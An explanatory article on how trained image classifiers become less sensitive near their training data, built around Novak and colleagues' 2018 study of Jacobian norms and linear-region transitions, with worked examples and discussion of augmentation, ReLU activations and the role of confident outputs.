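# Robustness of neural networks near their training data, and the effects of data augmentation and ReLU activations

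## What does it mean for a network to be robust near its training data?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class, such as a 97% probability that a picture shows the digit 3. The classifier is robust around a given picture if small changes to the pixels change those probabilities only slightly, and sensitive there if the probabilities change a lot.

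Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) found in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that trained image classifiers are less sensitive to small random input changes near their training data than elsewhere in the input space. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) and ReLU activations are associated with even lower sensitivity.

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that a claim of robustness has to specify what stays stable, what changes, over what range, and how much deviation is tolerated. For Novak and colleagues, the class probabilities should stay stable under tiny random shifts of the pixel values. They compare sensitivity at different points in the input space and between networks, without setting a tolerance.

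### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier first computes one raw score per class. These scores are its logits, $z_1, \dots, z_n$. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Only differences between logits matter here. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were.

The network has layers of units between its input and its logits. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function $\max(x, 0)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

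A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, as *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) shows. Each unit multiplies its weighted sum by one if the sum is positive (the unit is "on") and by zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). If we fix which units are on, each layer is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant, and a chain of affine maps is also affine. The input space therefore splits into linear regions, and the network computes a single affine function within each region.

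### A network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, three ReLU units and two classes, A and B:

$$h_1 = \max(x_1, 0), \quad h_2 = \max(x_2, 0), \quad h_3 = \max(x_1 + x_2 - 1, 0),$$
$$z_A = 2h_1 - h_3, \qquad z_B = h_2 + h_3.$$

Each unit switches on or off along one of three lines, $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, which cut the plane into seven regions.

| Units that are on | Where | $z_A$ | $z_B$ |
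|---|---|---|---|
| none | $x_1<0,\ x_2<0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $h_1$ | $x_1>0,\ x_2<0,\ x_1+x_2<1$ | $2x_1$ | $0$ |
| $h_2$ | $x_1<0,\ x_2>0,\ x_1+x_2<1$ | $0$ | $x_2$ |
| $h_1, h_2$ | $x_1>0,\ x_2>0,\ x_1+x_2<1$ | $2x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $h_1, h_3$ | $x_1>0,\ x_2<0,\ x_1+x_2>1$ | $x_1-x_2+1$ | $x_1+x_2-1$ |
| $h_2, h_3$ | $x_1<0,\ x_2>0,\ x_1+x_2>1$ | $1-x_1-x_2$ | $x_1+2x_2-1$ |
| all | $x_1>0,\ x_2>0,\ x_1+x_2>1$ | $x_1-x_2+1$ | $x_1+2x_2-1$ |

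Three units could have eight on-off patterns, but only seven occur here, because two negative inputs never sum to more than one and so $h_3$ cannot be on alone. Seven is also the maximum number of linear regions for any single layer of three ReLU units on two inputs. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives the maximum for $n_1$ units on $n_0$ inputs as $\sum_{j=0}^{n_0}\binom{n_1}{j}$, which here is $1+3+3=7$.

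The input-output Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the logits of a ReLU network it is a product of the weight matrices with diagonal matrices of ones and zeros between them, as Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) write it in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. In the triangle where only $h_1$ and $h_2$ are on, this gives

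$$J = \begin{pmatrix}2&0&-1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Where all three units are on, the middle matrix is the identity and the logit Jacobian becomes

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The point $(0.5, 0.25)$ lies in the triangle and has logits $1$ and $0.25$. A step of $0.1$ along $x_1$ changes them by exactly $J \cdot (0.1, 0) = (0.2, 0)$, because the step stays inside the region. At $(1, 0.5)$, where all units are on, the same step raises both logits by $0.1$.

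A longer step, from $(0.5, 0.25)$ to $(0.8, 0.45)$, crosses the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. The Jacobian at the starting point predicts a change of $(0.6, 0.2)$, but the true change is $(0.35, 0.45)$ because $h_3$ switches on at that line. Crossing from one linear region to the next is called a transition.

The probabilities behave differently from the logits. At $(0.5, 0.25)$ softmax assigns class A a probability of $0.679$, and the step of $0.1$ along $x_1$ raises it to $0.721$. At $(1, 0.5)$ the same step leaves the probabilities exactly where they were, since both logits rise together. Any statement about a Jacobian must therefore specify whether the outputs are logits or softmax probabilities. With two classes the link between them is short:

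$$\nabla p_A = p_A\, p_B\, (\nabla z_A - \nabla z_B).$$

At $(0.5, 0.25)$ this gradient is about $(0.436, -0.218)$. The linear estimate of the rise over the step is therefore $0.044$, slightly more than the true $0.042$, because softmax is nonlinear even inside a region where the logits are linear. The factor $p_A p_B$ shrinks toward zero as one class takes nearly all the probability, so the softmax Jacobian can be small even where the logits change quickly with the input.

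Larger networks have the same structure with more complicated boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) explain in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that in a deep network, the boundary of a later unit bends where it meets the boundary of an earlier one. They also note that different on-off patterns don't always mean different linear regions, because many patterns produce the same affine function when a whole layer is off. For almost all choices of weights, though, most patterns belong to different linear regions, so researchers can detect a transition by watching for a unit that switches. Novak and colleagues count transitions along a path this way.

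Local complexity is a related quantity that measures the density of linear-region boundaries around given inputs. Its definition differs between papers. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) defines it by adding random noise to the biases, taking the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume around an input, and averaging over the data.

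### Random noise and the worst direction

To get a single number out of the Jacobian, suppose that noise adds to each input coordinate an independent Gaussian value with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Write $\Delta x$ for the whole perturbation. For small noise the output changes by about $J\Delta x$, so output $i$ changes by $\sum_j J_{ij}\Delta x_j$. Squaring this sum produces products $\Delta x_j \Delta x_k$. Their mean is zero when $j \neq k$, because the coordinates are independent, and $\sigma^2$ when $j = k$. Only the squared entries survive:

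$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\Delta x) - f(x)\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\,\|J\Delta x\|^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 = \sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. It measures the average response to small random perturbations. Novak and colleagues average the Frobenius norm of the softmax Jacobian over test points and call the result the Jacobian norm. Computing it does not require the correct labels.

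The identity also applies to networks other than classifiers. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses it to estimate how strongly a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, amplifies noise in its observations.

Worst-case robustness to small perturbations depends on the spectral norm of $J$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any step. In the triangle of the worked example, the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ and the spectral norm is $2$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ has a root-mean-square length of $0.014$ and moves the logits by about $0.022$ (root mean square). A step of length $0.014$ entirely along $x_1$ moves them by $0.028$.

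When a network has only two inputs, its average and worst-case sensitivity to a small step are close. The gap can be much larger for an image, which has hundreds or thousands of inputs, because a random step spreads its length over all of them, while an attacker can put the whole length into the direction that changes the output most. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so a very small Frobenius norm limits the worst case for infinitesimal steps. But if the Frobenius norm is moderate, the network can still be steep in one direction even when it is flat in thousands of others.

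Accuracy does not determine sensitivity either. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with and without a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian. Test accuracy was nearly the same, at 99.0% with the penalty and 98.9% without it, but the norm itself was about 1 with the penalty and about 33 without it.

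### The data manifold

Real images fill very little of the input space. As Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, drawing pixel values at random would, for all practical purposes, never produce a natural image. Yet slightly deforming a natural image usually yields another natural image. These two observations motivate the manifold hypothesis, which is that real data lie on or near a smooth, lower-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs. Studies of image data support this hypothesis, with estimated dimensions orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

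Taken literally, the hypothesis is probably false. Work reviewed in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) suggests that images of different classes lie on separate surfaces with different dimensions. In *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, Jones and Lanners (2026) object to the word "manifold". A manifold has the same dimension everywhere and no branching points, and they hold that most real data violate both conditions. For example, three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional, but they do not form a manifold because they branch. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject a smooth surface for the vectors that language models use to represent pieces of text.

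Claims about robustness near the data mostly require only the weaker part of the manifold hypothesis, that real data occupy a thin part of the space. This gives "moving away from the data" a meaning. It also implies that random pixel noise almost always pushes an image off the manifold, because nearly all directions lead away from a thin set. Nobody has a formula for the manifold of natural images, so experiments use approximations. Novak and colleagues, for example, shift an image sideways and treat the path through the shifted copies as lying close to the manifold.

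### Three meanings of "near"

Researchers use "near the data" in at least three ways, and a result in one of them need not carry over to the others.

The Jacobian at a data point describes how the network's output responds to an infinitesimal step from that point. For the logits of a ReLU network, this description stays exact up to the nearest boundary between linear regions, but it contains no information about the slope beyond that boundary.

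Robustness can be defined over a **ball of fixed radius**, which contains every input within some distance $\epsilon$ of a data point. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) separates two versions of this definition. Classification robustness requires the correct class to keep the highest score throughout the ball, and standard robustness requires the output to move by no more than a set amount $\delta$. In the worked example, the nearest point to $(0.5, 0.25)$ where class B has the same score as class A is $(0.2, 0.4)$, about $0.335$ away. The predicted class therefore stays A throughout a ball of radius $0.3$, although the logits vary. In a ball of radius $0.1$, the logits move by at most $0.2$.

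An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. If A is the correct class at $(0.5, 0.25)$, then $(0.19, 0.41)$ is an adversarial example for a radius of $0.35$. The usual way to find one in a real network is projected gradient descent, which *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes as repeatedly changing the input to increase the loss (the error that training minimizes) while staying inside the ball. Random sampling is a poor substitute for this search because, as Casadio and colleagues warn, it makes networks look more robust than they are.

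Robustness near the training data can mean robustness to a modest change of distribution, such as photographs taken in fog or with a different camera. A foggy photograph can differ from the clear one in every pixel, and so can lie far outside any small ball around it, even though a person would call the two similar. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) measures average accuracy under 75 such corruptions and distinguishes this from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst case over small changes tailored to the classifier.

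The central finding of Novak and colleagues concerns average robustness to infinitesimal input changes, so it is compatible with adversarial examples existing a short distance from the same training images.

### Augmentation, adversarial training and the generalization gap

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data, such as shifted or flipped images, that keep their original labels. The engineer chooses alterations that they believe should not affect the label. For example, a shifted image of a cat still shows a cat, but a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so keeping its label would be wrong.

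Adversarial training uses worst-case perturbed inputs, which an attack algorithm finds anew at each training step. In place of the ordinary loss $L(x, y)$ on an input $x$ with label $y$, it minimizes

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} L(x', y),$$

the highest loss anywhere in the ball around $x$. In practice the attack only approximates this maximum.

The generalization gap is a network's accuracy on its training images minus its accuracy on test images, which are not used in training. A network that classifies all its training images and 60% of the test images correctly has a gap of 40 percentage points. Most of the networks that Novak and colleagues compare reach 100% training accuracy, so among those a smaller gap means higher test accuracy.

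## What did the 2018 experiments find near and away from training data?

The generalization gap often shrinks as networks get larger, even among networks that all fit their training images perfectly. Classical theory instead predicts that test accuracy will fall beyond some size, because a network with more weights can represent more functions, including many that fit the training images but fail on others.

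Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, found no drop in test accuracy as networks grew. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet test error kept falling as the layer grew, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples. Test error also fell with size when they changed 5% of the labels at random to give large networks some noise to memorize.

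None of these results needed an explicit penalty on complexity, so Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that the training procedure itself favors functions that are simple in some sense, though they did not know which. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias, and the review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes it as a widely studied possible explanation for why large networks generalize.

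Novak and colleagues saw the same pattern in fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. They examined 2,160 such networks that classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The one that generalizes best has about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest network that can fit the images. Its training loss is many orders of magnitude higher than that of some networks that generalize worse, so a looser fit to the training images does not explain why the small networks do worse.

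Their proposed solution is to measure how complex a function is near the data rather than over the whole input space. In their example, $x^3 \sin x$ is far more complicated than $x$ over a long interval. Between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, however, $x^3 \sin x$ never exceeds $10^{-8}$ and is nearly constant, while $x$ still changes. Similarly, a large network might compute a function that is complicated overall but nearly flat around real images.

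### Counting transitions along a closed path

The Jacobian norm measures the slope within a linear region. To measure how often the slope changes, Novak and colleagues also counted transitions between linear regions along paths through the input space. They adapted the method from *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016).

At an input $z$, each unit gets a code for the linear piece it is on. For a ReLU unit the code is 0 or 1. For ReLU6, the activation function $\min(\max(x,0),6)$, it is 0, 1 or 2, because the function becomes flat again above 6. The codes of all units together form a vector $c(z)$. Novak and colleagues place $k$ equally spaced points $z_0, \dots, z_{k-1}$ on a closed path and add up the changes in code between neighbors:

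$$t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \|c(z_i) - c(z_{i+1})\|_1, \qquad z_k = z_0.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

In the three-unit network from the worked example, the boundaries are the lines $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. A circle of radius $0.5$ around $(0.3, 0.3)$ crosses each line twice, so $t = 6$. A circle of radius $0.2$ around the same point crosses none of them, so $t = 0$.

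The points have to be dense enough to catch every crossing. With only two points on the larger circle, at $(0.8, 0.3)$ and $(-0.2, 0.3)$, the codes are $(1,1,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and the count is 4. This count misses both crossings of $x_2 = 0$, because the second unit switches off and on again between the two points. Novak and colleagues use $2^{20}$ points per path, about a million.

Each transition counts as one, however much the slope changes there. Adding up the sizes of the changes in the Jacobian would measure the function's curvature along the path, but this takes much more computation.

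### Three kinds of ellipse

Novak and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 units on MNIST. To compare different parts of the input space, they measured the Jacobian norm and the density of transitions along three kinds of closed path: a random ellipse, an ellipse through three training images of different classes, and one through three training images of the same class. They averaged the results over 128 training runs.

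An MNIST image has $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels, and after rescaling, every image lies at a distance of $\sqrt{784} = 28$ from the origin. The random ellipse consists of the points $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$, where the entries of $a$ and $b$ are independent Gaussian values with mean zero and variance one. The mean squared distance of such a point from the origin is $784(\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 784$ at every angle. The ellipse is therefore about as far from the origin as the digits are, but it is extremely unlikely to pass near any digit.

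An ellipse through three training images $x_1, x_2, x_3$ reaches them a third of a turn apart, at angles $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3$. Every point on it is a mixture of the three images:

$$z(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1 + 2\cos(\theta - \theta_i)}{3}\, x_i.$$

The weights sum to one at every angle. At $\theta_1$ they are $1, 0, 0$, which gives the first image. Halfway between the first two images they are $\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13$, so the input is two overlaid digits minus a faint copy of the third. This mixture does not look like a digit if the images show a 1, a 4 and a 7, but it is more likely to resemble a 4 if all three show a 4. A path through three 4s should therefore stay closer to the data manifold, though Novak and colleagues note that this need not hold for datasets more complex than MNIST.

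Along the ellipses through training images, both measures drop sharply near the three images and rise between them. They rise more between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Along the random ellipse, sensitivity stays uniform.

The labels alone explain part of the difference between classes. If the network is certain that one image is a 1 and the next is a 4, its probability vectors at the two images are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the Jacobian norm integrated along the path between the images must be at least $\sqrt{2}$. Between two images of a 4, this integral can be close to zero.

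Transitions have no such minimum, since the predicted class can change within a single linear region. They also don't involve softmax, which can make the Jacobian norm small just because the network is confident. The drop in transitions is therefore clearer evidence that training simplifies the function near the data.

### Slices before and after training

Novak and colleagues also drew transition boundaries on a flat slice through three MNIST training images, before and after training a network with 15 layers of 300 ReLU6 units. They trained it on images randomly shifted, flipped and rotated by quarter turns, and drew only the boundaries from the last layer before the logits. After training, the boundaries were very unevenly spread, and the three images lay in areas with fewer of them.

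Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, later drew the same kind of slice for a ReLU network with three layers of 64 units. They calculated every boundary exactly and found about 40,000 regions in the slice. During training, the regions first grew and then shrank. Hanin and Rolnick describe their pictures as qualitatively different from earlier ones and suggest that the change from ReLU6 to ReLU may be part of the reason.

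The researchers also measured the distance to the nearest region boundary from 10,000 random inputs, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of the MNIST pixels. The distances were similar when they used training or test images instead.

This result is hard to reconcile with a large drop in transition density around the data, but the experiments differ in several ways. Hanin and Rolnick used networks with biases and fewer layers. The distance to the nearest boundary also depends on a single unit at each input, while a count along a path includes every unit that switches. Their result still makes the drop in transitions less certain than the drop in the Jacobian norm.

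### Sensitivity and generalization across thousands of networks

The ellipses compare one network's sensitivity at different inputs. To find out whether less sensitive networks also generalize better, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, with images cropped to the central $24 \times 24$ pixels.

The networks had between 2 and 65 layers and between 1 and 65,536 units per layer. They varied in activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and the scale of the initial weights, and some were trained on random labels. Small networks are overrepresented because computing was limited. Novak and colleagues trained only a few networks of the greatest width, all with two layers. They believe the imbalance did not bias the findings, because they saw no sign of bias in smaller sweeps where they ran every configuration.

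To study generalization separately from the ability to fit the training data, the researchers kept only networks that fit it almost perfectly. For CIFAR-10, they kept the 2,160 networks with 100% training accuracy. For CIFAR-100, they accepted 99.9% and kept 2,097 networks. A smaller sweep, with 144 combinations of width, depth and activation function for each dataset, added MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

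On all four datasets, networks with a lower Jacobian norm at the test images tended to have a smaller generalization gap. The norm of the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well.

This may answer the puzzle about size, since a large network can have a small Jacobian norm around real images. It doesn't explain why large networks learn such functions. Novak and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a large network has many robust ways to fit the same images, while a small one has so few ways to fit them that it needs extreme weights.

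The relationship is weaker for individual images. The test images with the highest Jacobian norms are mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images have norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified images. This is consistent with a formula Novak and colleagues derive relating the norm to the loss.

### Changing one setting at a time

Because the networks differed in many settings, any of those settings could explain a correlation. Novak and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in only one setting. When that setting was the labels or the optimizer, both networks had to reach 100% training accuracy.

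One comparison pairs networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, so its test accuracy should stay near the 10% expected from guessing, about 90 percentage points below its training accuracy. The networks trained on random labels have higher Jacobian norms and more transitions than their counterparts. This is expected, because similar images often have different random labels, so the function has to change quickly between them.

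The experiments also compare mini-batch training, which uses a random sample of 128 or 512 images for each optimizer step, with full-batch training, which uses all 50,000. The full-batch networks have larger generalization gaps and higher Jacobian norms than their mini-batch counterparts.

It is unclear how much of this is due to batch size, because the pairs also differ in their optimizer. The full-batch networks in the sweep used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients, and none of the mini-batch networks did.

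Data augmentation and ReLU activations also go with smaller gaps and lower Jacobian norms in paired comparisons.

### Where transition counts fail

Novak and colleagues count transitions along a path through horizontally shifted copies of a test image. Across the full set of networks, which differ in size, these counts do not generally correlate with the generalization gap, because they depend strongly on the number of units.

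Hanin and Rolnick explain where this dependence comes from. In a network with random weights, each unit adds on average a constant number of region boundaries along a line. The average number of regions on a stretch of the line is therefore proportional to the number of units:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regions}] \approx \text{length} \times T \times \text{units},$$

where $T$ is the number of points at which the activation function changes slope (one for ReLU, two for ReLU6). In their MNIST experiments, the number of regions along a line started out close to the number of units. It dipped slightly early in training and then recovered, but never moved far from its initial value. A network with ten times as many units therefore crosses roughly ten times as many boundaries, almost regardless of what it has learned.

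The Jacobian has no such built-in dependence on size. For a cropped CIFAR-10 image, it always has 10 rows, one per class, and $24 \times 24 \times 3 = 1{,}728$ columns, one per input value.

Transition counts also fail to follow the generalization gap in the comparison of full-batch with mini-batch training. Network size cannot explain this, since the two networks in each pair have the same number of units. The counts do agree with the Jacobian norm in the paired comparisons for labels, augmentation and activation functions.

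### Earlier theory

There was already a theoretical reason to expect a link between the Jacobian and generalization. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, start from the margin $\gamma$ of a training image, which is the distance to the nearest input that the network assigns to another class. Before the predicted class can change, the output has to move by some amount $o$, which is larger the further the correct class is ahead of the runner-up. The output can move no further than the length of the input step times the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian along the way. This gives

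$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{o}{\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \gamma} \|J(x')\|_2}.$$

Suppose that every training image has a margin of more than $\gamma$ and that the data lie on a $k$-dimensional manifold. We can cover the manifold with balls of radius $\gamma/2$. Two points in the same ball are at most $\gamma$ apart, so a new image gets the correct label if its ball contains a training image of its class. Errors can come only from balls without such an image, and with more training images there are fewer new images in such balls. For $m$ training images and $N$ classes, the generalization gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

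$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 2 \cdot N \cdot 2^{k+1} C^k}{\gamma^k m}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the manifold.

If the Jacobian's largest spectral norm halves and $o$ stays the same, the guaranteed margin doubles and the first term shrinks by a factor of $2^{k/2}$, which is 32 for a ten-dimensional manifold. The numbers of layers and weights do not appear in the bound, so a large network can satisfy it as easily as a small one.

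However, the bound is too loose to predict actual gaps. With ten classes, $k = 10$ and $\gamma = C/5$, the first term drops below one only with more than 100 billion training images. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) call almost all existing bounds vacuous for current deep learning tasks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*.

Novak and colleagues regard their experiments as empirical support for the conclusions of Sokolić and colleagues. The support is indirect because the experiments measure the average Frobenius norm at the test images, while Sokolić and colleagues' bound involves the largest spectral norm anywhere in a neighborhood of each training image. The average can be small even if the network's output changes sharply in one direction a short distance from a test image.

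### Correlation and cause

Jiang and colleagues point out that Novak and colleagues studied only the correlation between their measures and generalization. To show how misleading this can be, they imagine a measure that depends only on a network's depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random. They scored it with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated and $-1$ if they are opposite. Across their convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filter at every position in an image), this measure would reach $\tau = 0.362$ with the generalization gap. When they varied one setting at a time and averaged the results over all settings, the score fell to 0.11.

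Comparing pairs that differ in one setting does not remove the problem. For example, changing the optimizer could lower the Jacobian norm and separately improve generalization, even if the norm itself has no effect. Jiang and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from random labels, because they change the dataset artificially and we may not learn much about ordinary training from them.

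A more direct test is to reduce the Jacobian's magnitude during training and see whether test accuracy improves. In *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (2019), a penalty on a Jacobian improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a variety of settings, including training with a low learning rate and without data augmentation, where networks typically generalize less well. But the penalty was on derivatives with respect to the network's hidden layers, not the pixels.

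Hoffman and colleagues penalized derivatives with respect to the pixels, and test accuracy on MNIST barely changed. But their network already had almost 99% accuracy without the penalty, so this doesn't rule out a larger effect on harder images.

Even as a correlation, the finding covers only fully connected networks without biases. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every logit, so each linear region is a cone that extends outward from the origin. Networks with biases do not have this restriction.

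All the tasks are image classification. Novak and colleagues think the correlation reflects a property of natural images, namely that a small change in the pixels rarely changes what a picture shows. They expect something similar in many other perceptual tasks but advise caution with tasks such as weather forecasting, where this property may not hold. They left more complex architectures to future work, and *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) examined the question for convolutional networks.

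## How much of the measured robustness comes from confident outputs?

A network that fits its training images perfectly usually gives them very confident outputs. Softmax is nearly flat at such outputs, so the Jacobian norm can be small even if the logits change quickly with the input. This effect could explain a large part of the drop in the norm near the training data, but existing experiments do not establish how much.

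Multiplying both logits of the two-class network from the worked example by ten shows how strong the effect can be. The predicted class stays the same at every input, and the nearest point where class B ties with class A is still $0.335$ away from $(0.5, 0.25)$. The logits are ten times as steep, but class A's lead at $(0.5, 0.25)$ grows from $0.75$ to $7.5$. This raises its probability from $0.679$ to $0.9994$, and the Frobenius norm of the softmax Jacobian falls from $0.689$ to $0.0175$. By this measure the network is 39 times less sensitive, although an attacker needs the same step as before to change its prediction.

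Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further weight updates mostly scale up the logits. This doesn't change the predicted classes, but it lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$, so increasing the weights of a 20-layer network by 12% makes its logits almost ten times larger.

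Prieto and colleagues used small networks and tasks such as addition modulo 113, so their result may not fully carry over to image classifiers. However, Novak and colleagues also trained networks without biases using cross-entropy loss, many for about half a million steps.

### The formula linking the Jacobian norm to the loss

Novak and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the Jacobian norm at a single input. For $n$ classes, differentiating softmax gives the gradient of the correct class's probability:

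$$\nabla p_y = p_y\Big[(1-p_y)\nabla z_y - \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \nabla z_j\Big].$$

The squared length of this vector contains a term for each logit gradient and cross terms between the gradients of different logits. The derivation drops the cross terms without comment, which is exact if those gradients are at right angles to each other:

$$\|\nabla p_y\|^2 \approx p_y^2\Big[(1-p_y)^2\|\nabla z_y\|^2 + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j^2\|\nabla z_j\|^2\Big].$$

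The next step assumes that the squared length of a logit gradient is about $M$ for every class and every input, where $M$ is the average over all classes and test images. Novak and colleagues support this assumption by pointing to infinitely wide networks with fully Bayesian training. The entries of the logit Jacobian in these networks are independent random draws, so the sum of many squared entries should be nearly constant.

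Finite networks can violate this assumption. In the worked example's three-unit network, the squared gradients of $z_A$ and $z_B$ are $4$ and $1$ in the triangle, but $2$ and $5$ where all units are on.

The full Jacobian also contains the gradients of the other classes' probabilities. If the wrong classes share the remaining probability $1 - p_y$ equally, the result is

$$\|J\|_F \approx \frac{\sqrt{M}}{n-1}\,(1-p_y)\sqrt{n^2p_y^2+n-2}.$$

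For ten classes and $p_y = 0.5$, this is $\tfrac{0.5}{9}\sqrt{25+8} \approx 0.32$ times $\sqrt{M}$. Other probabilities give the following values:

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy loss | Jacobian norm divided by $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |

The norm hardly changes as the probability rises to one half, then falls almost in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. Between 0.5 and 0.999 it falls by a factor of about 280, even though the slope of the logits stays the same.

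Along an ellipse through training images, the top two classes are tied wherever the predicted class changes, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. At the images themselves, the probability of the correct class is usually close to one. The Jacobian norm would therefore dip at the images and rise between images of different classes even if the logits were equally steep everywhere. If $M$ were constant over the input space, as the derivation assumes, only confidence could cause the dips.

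### Confidently wrong predictions

The Jacobian norm doesn't depend on the labels, so a confident mistake looks as robust as a confident correct answer. If a network gives one class a probability of 0.999, the norm is about $0.0012\sqrt{M}$ whether that class is right or wrong.

The formula hides this if we simply set $p_y$ to zero, because the result is then $0.31\sqrt{M}$. It assumes that the nine wrong classes share the probability equally, which describes an undecided network and not a confidently wrong one. Novak and colleagues also give an approximate lower bound that does not need this assumption:

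$$\|J\|_F \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nM}{n-1}}\;p_y(1-p_y).$$

At $p_y = 0.001$, where the loss is 6.9, the bound is only about $0.001\sqrt{M}$, so two images with the same high loss can have Jacobian norms that differ by a factor of hundreds.

Novak and colleagues plotted 1,000 test images for a CIFAR-10 network with perfect training accuracy. The length of $\nabla p_y$ closely followed the theoretical curves, which peak near $p_y = 0.5$ and fall toward zero on both sides. Confident mistakes would also explain why some misclassified images have very low Jacobian norms in the paper's plots of five networks per dataset. Novak and colleagues suggest that the norm could help estimate how far to trust a prediction. A high norm may be a useful warning, but a confident mistake can have a low norm.

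### Do transition counts answer the objection?

Transitions between linear regions also become rarer near the training images. Confident outputs cannot explain this, because multiplying the logits by ten makes the outputs more confident but does not move the boundaries between regions.

Fewer transitions mean that the logits are closer to linear near the images, but they can still be very steep between boundaries.

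*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) questions whether the number of linear regions measures nonlinearity well, because a network can compute nearly the same function on neighboring regions. The paper proposes a measure called absolute deviation, which is the area between a logit's actual values along a path between two inputs and the straight line connecting its values at those inputs.

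In the three-unit network, the path from $(0.5, 0.25)$ to $(0.8, 0.45)$ crosses one boundary, and the absolute deviation of $z_A$ is $0.0225$. If $h_3$ enters the logits with a weight of $0.001$ instead of $1$, the path still crosses one boundary, but the deviation is a thousand times smaller.

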